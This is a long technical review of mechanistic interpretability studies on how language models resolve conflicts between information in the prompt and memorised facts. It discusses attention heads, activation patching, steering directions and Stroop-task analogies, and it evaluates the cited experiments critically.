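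These results also suggest that some heads keep the same effect across subjects and across all three conditions, even though others reverse. Li and colleagues chose the heads for the memorised answer using only questions about capitals, yet the same heads worked for athletes' sports, book authors and company headquarters. On the sports questions, JuICE raised the share of memorised answers from Gemma-2b after a coherent passage from 0% to 91.9%.

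### A head that learns two tasks

Li and colleagues also analysed mathematically how training could produce a head that serves both answers. Their model has two layers with one head each, and no MLPs. It learns two tasks:

- **Recall:** the sequence contains a token that stands for a subject, such as China's capital, and the model has to output the paired answer, Beijing.
- **Copying:** a trigger word appears early in the sequence, followed by an arbitrary word, and the model has to output that word when the trigger appears again.

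Both tasks end with the trigger word, so a sequence that contains a subject and an earlier trigger has two possible answers. The training data include no such conflicts, and neither do the Stroop network's.

The head in the first layer records which token came before each position. The head in the second layer does the rest, and four numbers describe its weights. C₁ sets how strongly it attends to the word after the earlier trigger, and C₂ how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ sets how strongly it promotes a word it copies, and C₄ how strongly it promotes the answer paired with a subject. In a sequence of T tokens with a conflict, the logits are approximately

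contextual answer = C₃e^(C₁) / (e^(C₁) + e^(C₂) + T − 2)

memorised answer = C₄e^(C₂) / (e^(C₁) + e^(C₂) + T − 2)

so the memorised answer wins if C₄e^(C₂) is larger than C₃e^(C₁). These numbers depend partly on how many examples of each task the model saw in training. Li and colleagues connect this with the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found. Strength therefore comes from practice here, as in the Stroop network, even though both answers pass through a single head.

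This example uses the paper's formulas to show what happens when the first head is removed. The values are invented, with C₁ = 5, C₂ = 3, C₃ = C₄ = 10 and T = 12.

| What the second head contributes | Contextual answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| First head removed | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Both heads removed in one run | 0 | 0 |
| Both heads' first-run outputs subtracted in a second run | −8.0 | +5.3 |

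Without the first head, the second can no longer locate the word that followed the trigger, so it attends mostly to the subject. This turns it from a context head into a memory head, although its weights have not changed. Removing both heads in one run makes the model answer at random, while JuICE produces the memorised answer.

Li and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual method of training, can build this second head from weights of zero in two steps. The head learns what to output for each token in the first step and where to attend in the second. The proof assumes that the first layer already works perfectly and that attention is linear, without softmax. It shows that training can produce a dual-purpose head, but Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that standard training encourages such heads. Their model has only one head in the layer that produces the answers, so both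 tasks have to share it, and the proof doesn't show that a model with hundreds of heads would tend to develop a shared one.

### Several contributions to one answer

Heads can also do two jobs when nothing in the prompt is false. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They found four kinds of component that raise the logit of "Italy":

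- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country of" and promote many countries, including Spain, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and do both jobs.
- **MLPs** at the last position also promote many countries without singling out the right one.

None of these has to determine the answer alone. The subject supports "Rome" and the relation supports "Spain", but both support "Italy". Subject heads can even promote answers unrelated to the question, as when a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country and one of them still promotes "basketball".

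The researchers identified mixed heads by splitting a head's output according to where the information came from. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to:

head output = sum over positions of (attention weight × information moved from that position)

Each term contributes separately to the logits, so a mixed head makes one update from the subject and another from the relation. The separation is imperfect, because earlier layers may already have copied information about the Colosseum to the words "country of". The dataset was also small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions.

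A mixed head's role could reverse when its attention shifts. Suppose a head copies "London" when it attends to London and recalls "Warsaw" when it attends to Poland. Each unit of attention on London adds 2 to London's lead, and each unit on Poland subtracts 2. With attention weights of 0.3 on London and 0.6 on Poland, the head contributes −0.6, so a researcher would call it a memory head. If a longer passage about London reverses the weights, the same two operations contribute +0.6, and the researcher would call it a context head. Li and colleagues did not split their heads' outputs this way, so nobody knows whether this explains heads 9.3 and 13.5.

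### What would show two competing processes

*Summing Up the Facts* shows why positive and negative contributions to a logit difference are weak evidence of a conflict. For almost any two words, some heads will add more to one word's logit and some to the other's. Suppose we scored the Colosseum prompt by Italy's logit minus Spain's. A relation head that always promotes Spain slightly more than Italy would count against the right answer, and we might call it a "Spain head". But nothing in the prompt suggests that the Colosseum is in Spain, and the head would do the same for any building.

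In the paper's example, a network has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant term adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". For 12, "true" leads by 0.5, and for 4 it trails by 0.5. The constant counts against "true" for every number, but without it the network would wrongly answer "true" for 4. It sets how much evidence is needed to answer "true" and contains no evidence about any particular number.

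To show that two processes compete, an experimenter would have to change each one without changing the other. For example, replacing Poland with an invented country should remove the memory process's support for Warsaw without changing the context process's support for London. Each process should also keep its role on other prompts, such as the three used by Li and colleagues. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, the effect of removing the supporting and opposing heads together is close to the sum of the effects of removing each group alone, but L11.H4 changes role between tasks.

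### Pathways made of information

A defender of the two-pathway account can reply that a pathway could be defined by the information that leads to one answer, rather than by the heads that carry it. Two pathways could then share some heads. The Stroop model gives each colour and word its own unit, but Cohen and colleagues' wider framework allows pathways to share modules and representations to be distributed over many units. The Stroop effect also does not depend on having a separate unit for each instruction. In *A Distributed Spiking Neuron Model of Attention in the Stroop Task*, Caron and Stewart built a model whose attention mechanism is distributed over many simulated neurons, and it still produced interference and facilitation.

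For transformers, the best support for this reply comes from Huang and Hahn's *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). They divided the residual stream into subspaces, or groups of directions, that share as little information as possible, without using labels for context or memory. They then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict memorised facts. For example, one prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeats the sentence without its last word. The contextual answer is Literature and the memorised answer is Physics. The model gave the contextual answer about 60% of the time.

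Huang and Hahn made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model has nothing to recall but can still copy "Literature". In the other, they replaced only the first mention, which leaves the memory intact but removes the match that copying relies on. They then patched one subspace at a time from a run on an altered prompt into the run on the original.

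One subspace, with 256 of the stream's 1,536 dimensions, affected only the memorised answer. Patching it from the prompt with nothing to recall raised contextual answers to 100%, while patching it from the other altered prompt left the rate of memorised answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only the contextual answer. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that affected one answer but barely affected the other.

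This comes close to meeting the first test, because each kind of information can change without the other. It does not meet the second, because Huang and Hahn used only one form of conflict and did not check whether the subspaces keep their roles after a coherent passage. They also caution that the circuits behind these effects are unknown.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, reached a similar conclusion in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They argue that a single direction in the residual stream cannot represent the contributions of context and memory separately. One number can show which source is stronger, but not whether both are strong or both are weak. They trained two directions, one for each source. In 83% to 96% of cases, changing the amounts along these directions reproduced the answers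 the models gave when explicitly told to use one source or the other. However, the training forced the two directions to be at right angles, so their separation is partly built in.

Defining pathways by information makes the two-pathway account compatible with mixed heads and with heads that reverse, but also easier to satisfy, since any answer must depend on some information. The independence test keeps the account from being trivial, and a shared head can fail that test. A head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to London leaves less for Poland. In the worked example from Li and colleagues' model, the memorised answer's logit is 6.5 when the head cannot find the contextual answer and 1.1 when it can. The contextual answer weakens the memorised one inside the head, before the two are compared in the logits. This fits Cohen and colleagues' wider framework but not their 1990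 network.

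## An internal switch between context and memory

Context heads, memory heads and suppression heads all make a particular answer more or less likely. The Stroop network also has task demand units, which represent the instruction and favour neither "red" nor "green".

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in transformers. They reasoned that to follow an instruction about which source to use, a model must at least retrieve the memorised answer, retrieve the contextual answer, and decide between them. They then tried to find the layers responsible for each step.

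### Pairs of prompts that differ in one line

Each prompt contains a context, an instruction and a question. For example, the context gives London as the capital of France, and the model is asked for the capital of France. The instruction is either "Ignore the context", which makes Paris the right answer, or "Only listen to the context", which makes it London. The researchers measured *pair accuracy*, which counts a pair of prompts, one with each instruction, as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always copied the answer from the context would get half the prompts right but have a pair accuracy of zero.

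Most of the contexts were paragraphs generated by a language model, covering 23 kinds of fact. One describes how the Finnish-born artist Pasi Rautiainen is attached to Tunisia, and the question is which country he is a citizen of. The word "Finnish" reveals the real answer, so in this case at least, the model could reject the false claim and still answer from the context.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B on this task, which means they trained them further on examples of it. All three were *instruct* models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, whereas a *base* model has only learned to predict text. After fine-tuning, the models reached a pair accuracy of 85% to 95%. Without fine-tuning, Llama reached about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples.

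After training on the lines "Context weight: 0" and "Context weight: 1", Llama also followed the worded instructions, so it had learned more than a response to two fixed phrases. Training on the words transferred poorly to the numbers, however. Accuracy fell sharply on arithmetic. In one example, the context redefines 5 as 9 before a question about (5 + 1)/2, so the model has to calculate the contextual answer rather than copy it.

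### Finding the layers

The researchers used activation patching on the fine-tuned models. They replaced only the attention outputs at the last position, because attention brings information there from earlier words. The table shows their four pairs of runs.

| Aim | Run that supplies the activations | Run that receives them | Answer if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the instruction | "Ignore the context" | "Only listen to the context" | Paris instead of London |
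| Locate the instruction, in reverse | "Only listen to the context" | "Ignore the context" | London instead of Paris |
| Locate the memorised answer | Asks about France, ignoring the context | Asks about Italy, ignoring the context | Paris instead of Rome |
| Locate the contextual answer | Context gives London, model must follow it | Context gives Rome, model must follow it | London instead of Rome |

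Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are over four billion possible combinations of layers to patch, and the researchers searched in steps. They patched layers from the bottom up until the supplying run's answer reached a probability of 88% somewhere in the network. They then removed layers from the patch, starting with the earliest, as long as the answer stayed that probable. If later layers lowered the answer's probability again, they patched those too, until the answer led by 30 percentage points at the output. To read answers partway through the network, they used the model itself to translate the residual stream into a word, which they considered more reliable than the logit lens.

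| Information | Attention layers that matter in fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 12 to 16, in both directions |
| Memorised answer | Mainly 13 to 18, plus 24 |
| Contextual answer | 24 and later |

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the model's answer from London to Paris or from Paris to London. When the patch produced London, the city became readable only after layer 24, well above the last patched layer, so the patched layers had passed on the instruction rather than the city.

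MLPs at the last position mattered less than attention layers. Replacing all of the MLPs' outputs raised the probability of the other run's memorised answer to at most 54%, compared with 86% for patching seven attention layers.

Neither answer could be patched in effectively unless layer 24 was also patched. Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer uses the instruction to retrieve one answer or the other. They also describe it as suppressing the memorised answer, because in the France and Italy runs Paris was most probable between layers 17 and 23, then became less probable if layer 24 was not patched. But the unpatched layer came from the Italy run, so it may have lowered the probability of Paris simply by raising that of Rome.

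### Setting one number

An instruction with two possible values might need only one direction in the residual stream. Minder and colleagues looked for this direction at the end of layer 16. If h is the stream at the last position and u is a vector of length 1, then the dot product u · h measures how far h extends along u. The edit is

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The subtraction removes h's component along u, and the last term adds a component with a chosen value, c. The rest of h, at right angles to u, stays the same. For example, if u · h is 2 and c is −6, the edit subtracts 8u from h.

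To learn u, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. They set c to the value from the other prompt and, with the model's weights fixed, adjusted u until the edited run gave that prompt's answer. For the final test, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for the contextual answer or −6 for the memorised one.

Steering the fine-tuned Llama model this way gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instructions. The same direction also worked in versions of Llama without the fine-tuning. The ordinary instruct model reached 73% with no examples, far more than with the instruction in the prompt. The base model did better than the steered fine-tuned model with ten examples in its prompt, but scored 0% without them. Minder and colleagues attribute this score to its lack of training in following instructions. Steering was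 also relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model.

Mistral and Gemma each had a comparable direction of their own. In Gemma, the settings were 150 for context and −100 for memory. In Mistral, they were −5 for context and 5 for memory. The sign is arbitrary, since u could equally well point the other way.

This direction passes the part of the control test that L10H7, the suppression head in GPT-2 small, failed. The same two settings apply to every question, so the edit contains no information about London or Paris. It changes which source the model uses, whatever the answers are.

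In runs without an edit, versions of Llama that separated the two instructions more along u performed the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlation was above 0.87 in the other two model families. This suggests that the models themselves use the direction when they follow written instructions, though each correlation compares only a few versions of one model, some of them fine-tuned for the task.

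### Before or after the answers arrive

In the Stroop network, the instruction changes the strength of each signal before the pathways meet. A late switch would let both answers arrive at full strength, then pass one on and discard the other. The order of layers can help distinguish the two designs.

The data favour early control for the contextual answer. The instruction has reached the last position by layer 16, but London is not readable there until after layer 24. The switch therefore affects whether later layers retrieve London at all, rather than selecting it from two answers the model has already retrieved.

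The memorised answer is harder to locate, because the layers that bring it in (13 to 18) overlap with those that bring in the instruction (12 to 16). The patch that turned London into Paris may have carried part of "Paris" as well as the instruction. The one-number edit avoids this problem because it uses the same value, −6, for Paris and Rome, but it does not show when Paris arrives. Some support for Paris might be present by layer 16 under either instruction. Layer 24 would then either reinforce it or override it with London, which would be closer to late selection.

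Whether an answer has been retrieved also depends on the position in the prompt. The patches changed only the last position, yet the answer switched even though every earlier position still contained what the model had computed under the opposite instruction. The earlier positions must therefore keep the information needed for both answers, and the instruction can act by changing what attention collects from them. This resembles the Stroop network, where the instruction leaves the input units for ink and word unchanged and acts on the next stage.

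In the Stroop model, an unattended word still has a weak effect. If the transformer's switch works the same way, the source it is told to ignore should also keep some influence. These experiments did not test that prediction, and pair accuracy can't show it because it records only which answer wins. A better test would set c to several values between −6 and 6 and measure the logits of London and Paris separately. If the prediction holds, both logits should change gradually and the losing answer should keep some support at either end, whereas a late switch that discarded one answer would remove that support.

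The Stroop network has a separate task demand unit for each pathway, so both could be on at once, whereas with a single number, relying more on context means relying less on memory. One number was enough for Minder and colleagues' task because it never required a model to use both sources. They suggest testing models on questions that need context and memory together.

### Does the unedited model use the switch?

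Llama's sequence of layers comes from a model that Minder and colleagues had fine-tuned to separate the two instructions. The fine-tuning changed attention weights in all layers, and the search patched attention outputs. The fine-tuning may therefore have created the tidy order, or moved an existing process to different layers.

The 73% score in the ordinary instruct model is evidence that fine-tuning did not create the whole mechanism, because later layers of that model respond to the direction without having been trained on the task. But a model can respond to an artificial value that it never produces itself. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes this objection to several steering studies, including Minder and colleagues'. Its experiments therefore swap the values that arise naturally in two prompts, one of which presents the false claim with more authority.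 Minder and colleagues also swapped natural values while learning u, but only in the fine-tuned model.

Researchers can also find directions without fine-tuning. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares a model's average activations for a question alone with those for the same question after a conflicting passage. It takes the difference at the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest, then adds a multiple of that difference at the last position to shift the model between relying on the passage and relying on memory. This avoids the fine-tuning problem, but the difference might also reflect simply that a passage is present.

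One dimension may not be enough to control every choice between sources. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied a related task in Qwen2.5-3B, where something can have one value in reality and another in, say, a painting. Directions built by hand controlled the answer no better than random ones. Two learned dimensions gave nearly full control, and four gave full control. A single random direction is a poor baseline, because three random draws at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of answers.

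Llama's switch may also be specific to conflicts between stated answers, and may not remove the influence of prior probabilities on other tasks. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) repeated Minder and colleagues' analysis to try to stop a model from defaulting to answers with high prior probability. Steering towards context had minimal effect on performance, and steering at other strengths only reduced accuracy.

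### Steering by features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, controlled whether models answered from context or memory without fine-tuning them or writing instructions. They gave the models questions with passages that contradicted the models' memorised answers, sorted the prompts by which answer was given, and looked for internal features that differed between the two groups.

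The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, most of them zero, and can turn the list back into a vector. Zhao and colleagues kept the features that best predicted the model's choice. To steer towards memory, their method, SpARE, calculates two amounts for these features:

amount to remove = min(current value, average when the model follows context)

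amount to add = max(average when the model follows memory − current value, 0)

Each feature is associated with either context or memory. To steer towards memory, the method reduces context features and increases memory features. For example, if a context feature has a value of 3 and an average of 5, the method subtracts 3. If a memory feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, it adds 3. The method then converts both sets of changes back into vectors, scales them and applies them to the stream at the last position. To steer towards context, it does the reverse, reducing memory features and increasing context features.

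The table shows the percentage of desired answers on NQSwap, a set of questions with altered passages.

| Model | Memorised answers: unsteered | Steered to memory | Contextual answers: unsteered | Steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 26.6 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.2 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 26.3 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 73.8 |

Steering worked best in the middle layers. For Llama-3 8B, Zhao and colleagues edited layers 13 to 16, nearly the same layers that carried the instruction in Llama-3.1 8B. This agreement is useful because the two studies found their layers in different ways, and Zhao and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on the task. When they steered towards context at layer 15, the values in the residual stream became much more uneven from layer 19 onwards, as they do when the model follows the context without steering.

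However, the features may represent more than a choice of source. Prompts that a model answers from memory probably involve facts it knows better, so some of the features could reflect how familiar the question is. The researchers also tried each half of the edit alone. Removing the features of the unwanted source led the models to give neither answer, and adding the features of the desired source made them do worse than without steering.

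Removing SpARE's features alone has a different effect from taking attention away from one pathway in the Stroop network, which leaves the other pathway working. The features seem to support answering in general as well as selecting a source. Alternatively, removing them may leave the residual stream in a state that later layers can't use.

### Copying takes a smaller push

SpARE raised contextual answers by 28 to 35 percentage points on NQSwap, but memorised answers by only 18 to 22. It also raised contextual answers more than memorised ones on a second dataset. Zhao and colleagues found that every method they compared was less effective at changing contextual answers into memorised ones than the reverse. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they amplified single heads.

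Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, examined this asymmetry in three instruct models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences for 27 kinds of fact. One sentence makes a false claim, such as that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas in an unrelated remark about gardening. The steering vector is

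v = average activation for unrelated sentences − average activation for false claims

Adding v should make the model treat a false claim as irrelevant and answer from memory. Subtracting it should make the model copy from a sentence that it would otherwise ignore. Both edits use the same vector, so the multiplier shows how large each edit had to be. The table gives the best rates of exact answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, when the question came before the context.

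| | Steering to memory | Steering to context |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of v | +30 | −3 |
| Where the edit works | Only at the contextual answer's own token | At that token, the subject or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp loss | Little loss |
| Gemma-2 2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25% | 15% |

Inducing copying took a tenth of the push needed to induce recall, but it succeeded less often. When the context came before the question, the best rates of copying fell to 3%, 21% and 8%. The paper's subtitle describes copying as "easier to induce than recall", but the results support this only for the size of the push, not for the success rate.

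The two directions also started from different prompts. The context confidently stated a false answer in the prompts for steering to memory, but only mentioned the answer in those for steering to context, as in "Official logs include the Dublin entry." The model also had a standing instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one, and to use its own knowledge otherwise. Steering to memory therefore had to overcome both a strong claim and an instruction to copy it.

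A symmetrical switch could produce the same difference. In an invented example, a model answers from memory when its position on a line is above 0 and from context when it is below. A confident false claim puts it at −25, and a vague mention puts it at +2. Adding 30 switches the first answer to memory, and subtracting 3 switches the second to context, although the switch is equally sensitive in both directions. Unequal multipliers show that the model started further from one answer, and they do not require separate switches.

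Unequal effects would also be consistent with the Stroop model. Its task demand units act equally on both pathways, but the weaker colour pathway is still easier to disrupt. If copying is the stronger route in these transformers, recall would be harder to produce even with equal control over both routes.

The two studies differ on where steering works, which is harder to reconcile with a single switch. By steering at the last token, Minder and colleagues could make the model give either answer, but Farahani and colleagues could only make it copy from the context. Farahani and colleagues suggest that the model is already relying on the context by that point. Their vector may also represent something different, namely whether a particular statement is relevant to the question. When they added it at the false answer's token in Gemma-2 2B, later attention to that token fell and attention to the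 subject rose.

In the Stroop task, this would be like making the distracting word harder to see without changing the instruction. It would reduce interference, but not through a task demand unit. The difference could also come from the models, since Farahani and colleagues used smaller ones that had not been fine-tuned to switch sources. Testing both kinds of vector in the same model with the same prompts would separate these explanations.

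## A matched Stroop experiment on redefined words

The steering experiments did not settle whether a source the instruction excludes still has a weak effect on the answer, as it does in the Stroop network. Psychologists measure such effects in people by comparing a conflicting word with a neutral control. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Han-yu Wang (2026) devised a similar control for language models, using redefined words instead of false facts.

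### The interference score

In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The contextual answer is "forest", and the memorised answer is "hospital", which the model would favour without the glossary. The neutral version replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". The definition is still "forest", and the comparison is still between "forest" and "hospital".

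For each prompt, Wang calculated a margin:

margin = log P(contextual answer) − log P(memorised answer)

When each answer is a single token, this is the logit difference. The interference score is then

interference = average margin in the neutral versions − margin in the conflict version

A positive score means the familiar word reduced the contextual answer's lead. The table shows the margins for the doctor item in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with the odds calculated from them.

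| Prompt | Margin | Odds of "forest" over "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" defined as "forest" | 8.03 | about 3,100 to 1 |
| "Class" defined as "forest" | 16.78 | about 19 million to 1 |
| Average margin for six neutral words | 16.64 | about 17 million to 1 |

The interference is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61, so the familiar word divides the odds by about 5,500. "Forest" is still far more likely than "hospital". This item is an extreme case, since the same model's average interference over all items was 2.56.

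The neutral words include "record", "slot" and "type", which technical documents often define, whereas a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" is strange. Some of the lost margin could come from this strangeness rather than from the link between "doctor" and "hospital". Redefining a word such as "violin" would help separate the two effects, because the definition would be just as strange but "violin" has no special link to "hospital".

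Studies of people have a similar problem. In *The loci of Stroop effects*, Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021) point out that the same difference between two kinds of trial can count as conflict or facilitation, depending on which kind the researcher treats as the control.

### Interference in eleven models

Wang tested 176 items, each in four wordings, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. These averages amount to dividing the contextual answer's odds by about 4 and 15, respectively. Interference also varied with the kind of redefinition.

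| Kind of redefinition | Example | Memorised answer | Items | Average interference | Cases with positive interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 80 | 1.16 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | "fruit" | 36 | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another existing meaning | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 30 | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 30 | 2.54 | 84% |

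Interference also varied with the prompt's wording. It averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the definition as the rule of a game, and 1.75 when the definition came from a technical document.

In a regression that adjusted for several other differences, interference was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. This pattern is less consistent in the separate averages. The last two columns of the next table leave out the antonyms and are calculated from Wang's averages for the other three kinds, weighted by number of items.

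| Model | All items: base | All items: instruction-tuned | Without antonyms: base | Without antonyms: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 | 3.06 | 2.92 |

The instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest models show more interference than the base versions, while those of the three larger models show less. Most of this reduction comes from antonyms. When antonyms are excluded, tuning makes little difference in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the tuned version of Mistral-7B shows more interference than the base version. From the smaller to the larger Qwen and Gemma models, interference rises in the base versions and falls in the tuned ones. This pattern is tentative because each family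 has only two sizes, but it gives little reason to expect that scale alone removes interference.

### Stronger associations interfere more

In the Stroop network, the stronger pathway causes more interference. To test for this in language models, Wang removed the definition and asked each model for a word related to "doctor". Wang measured the strength of the ordinary association as log P(hospital) − log P(forest).

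Each additional unit of association strength predicted 0.086 more units of interference, or 0.114 after adjusting for word frequency, wording, model size and other differences. The adjusted slope was 0.202 for arbitrary redefinitions, 0.185 for technical ones, 0.150 for other existing meanings and 0.026 for antonyms, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For three of the four kinds of item, the link between strength and interference matches the Stroop model. This complements the training-frequency effects in the world-capitals task, because Wang measured strength inside each model instead of estimating it from how often a name appears in text, and measured the margin instead of only which answer won. But an association's strength results from training, so it corresponds more closely to the weights in the Stroop network than to the amount of practice.

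Each extra unit of preference for "hospital" reduces the lead of "forest" by at most a fifth of a unit. The reduction would be about one unit if the definition and the ordinary association simply added up at the output, each at full strength. The slope could also be below 1 because some of the preference for "hospital" may reflect how common the word is, which affects the neutral prompts as well and cancels out. Noise in the measurements would also flatten the slope.

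Even so, a slope this small suggests that the definition, or the instruction to use it, weakens the familiar association without eliminating it. The Stroop model predicts this for a source that receives no attention. In the network, an unattended word contributes 0.49 to the response, a little under a quarter of the 2.15 it contributes when attended. This fraction and Wang's slopes measure different things, however.

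### Restoring the lost margin

Wang used activation patching on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to find out where the margin is lost. The experiment included only antonym items with positive interference, 32 per model except for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had 14. Antonyms were the one kind of item in which stronger associations did not predict more interference.

A typical prompt states that in this game "small" means "big", then asks for a synonym of "small". Wang copied residual-stream activations from the neutral prompt into this one at up to three positions: the first "small", the word "big" and the second "small". The measure was

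recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

For example, if the margin is 8 in the conflict prompt and 16 in the neutral prompt, a patch that brings it to 12 recovers 50%. A negative value means the patch made the margin worse. The table shows recovery at the layer Wang selected for the three-position patch.

| Model | Layer | "Big" only | Both positions of "small" | All three positions |
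|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 3% | 89% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15 | −199% | 59% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 22% | 69% | 105% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 3 | 34% | 68% | 104% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 6% | 87% | 106% |

Patching one part of a state can recover more than 100% of the gap if the remaining parts move the answer back. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching separate parts of a state add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state, so one part's effect can exceed the total when others are negative. For this to explain the recovery in OLMo-1B, the rest of the prompt would have to lower the margin by about 6% of the gap.

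The high recovery at layers 2 and 3 is expected because the two prompts differ only in the word at the two "small" positions, and patching those positions that early comes close to replacing the word itself. The results from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are more informative because their patches came about halfway up the network, where information about "small" could already have reached the last position. The patch still restored nearly the whole margin, so most of the relevant information must reach the last position later. The familiar association therefore affects the answer in the second half of these two models, roughly where Jin and colleagues placed the conflict between capitals.

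The middle position can be used to test whether the sources interact earlier. "Big" is the same token in both prompts, but its activation differs because attention can bring it information about the previous word. In the Stroop network, the units for red ink have the same activations whatever the word is. If "small" weakened the new meaning at "big", the interference would begin before the two sources meet at the output.

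Adding "big" to the patch improved recovery by 11 to 36 percentage points over patching the two "small" positions alone. The advantage also held on average for items that Wang had not used to choose the layer, though less reliably in the two instruction-tuned models. But part of the advantage could be a side effect of mixing two prompts. If only the "small" positions come from the neutral run, the model is asked about "class" while the activation at "big" may still mark "big" as the definition of "small".

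Wang's single-position results suggest that such mismatches affect recovery. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching only the first "small" or only the second gave a recovery of about −240%, because the definition and the question then used different words. Patching only "big", which leaves both familiar words in place, recovered 22% and 34% in the two Gemma models but very little in Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-1B. In the tuned Qwen model, it had a large negative effect. The evidence for an early interaction therefore comes mainly from the Gemma models.

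### Does the new meaning lose support?

Wang next patched all three positions again, but took the activation at "big" from the neutral prompt of a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and averaged below zero in all five models. The table shows how the two patches changed each answer's logit compared with the unpatched conflict prompt.

| Model | Correct item: contextual answer | Correct item: memorised answer | Other item at "big": contextual answer | Other item at "big": memorised answer |
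|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | −12.79 | −5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −6.97 | −11.05 | −16.48 | −13.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | −8.04 | −6.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.78 | −5.60 | −16.92 | −8.03 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | −7.68 | −5.50 |

Both patches reduced support for the memorised answer, such as "tiny", and the patch that took "big" from another item reduced it more. But only the patch from the correct item restored the margin, because the other patch reduced support for the contextual answer even more. Wang concludes that weakening the memorised answer is not enough if the contextual answer loses too much support, and recommends examining the two logits separately.

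That conclusion is correct for the patches, but it doesn't show that "small" weakened the new meaning in the original prompt. The other item usually has a different contextual answer, such as "cold". In the early layers, its activation is still close to the vector for "cold", so the patched prompt resembles one in which "small" means "cold". A model that applied this definition correctly would stop favouring "big". Wang acknowledges this and says a cleaner test would take the activation from another item with the same contextual answer.

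The patch from the correct item is a better guide to the original conflict because it nearly reproduces the neutral margin, mainly by lowering the memorised answer. The contextual answer hardly rises in Gemma-2-2B and falls in the other four models. In reverse, these changes mean that "small" greatly boosts "tiny" without reducing the total support for "big". On these items, most of the interference comes from a stronger rival answer at the output, as the Stroop model would predict.

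Some of the falls in the logits may be shifts that affect every word equally, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift could account for part of the fall of 6.97 in the tuned Qwen model. Measuring each answer's logit against the average for many unrelated words would help to remove these shifts.

Antonyms are also unusual because "small" is strongly associated with "big" as well as with "tiny". The familiar word could weaken the new definition but also increase support for "big" through this association, and the two effects might cancel. In the doctor item, the familiar word has no obvious link to "forest", so any loss of support for the new meaning should be easier to see. A stronger rival may therefore be only part of the explanation for the other three kinds of item, but nobody has tested this by patching them.

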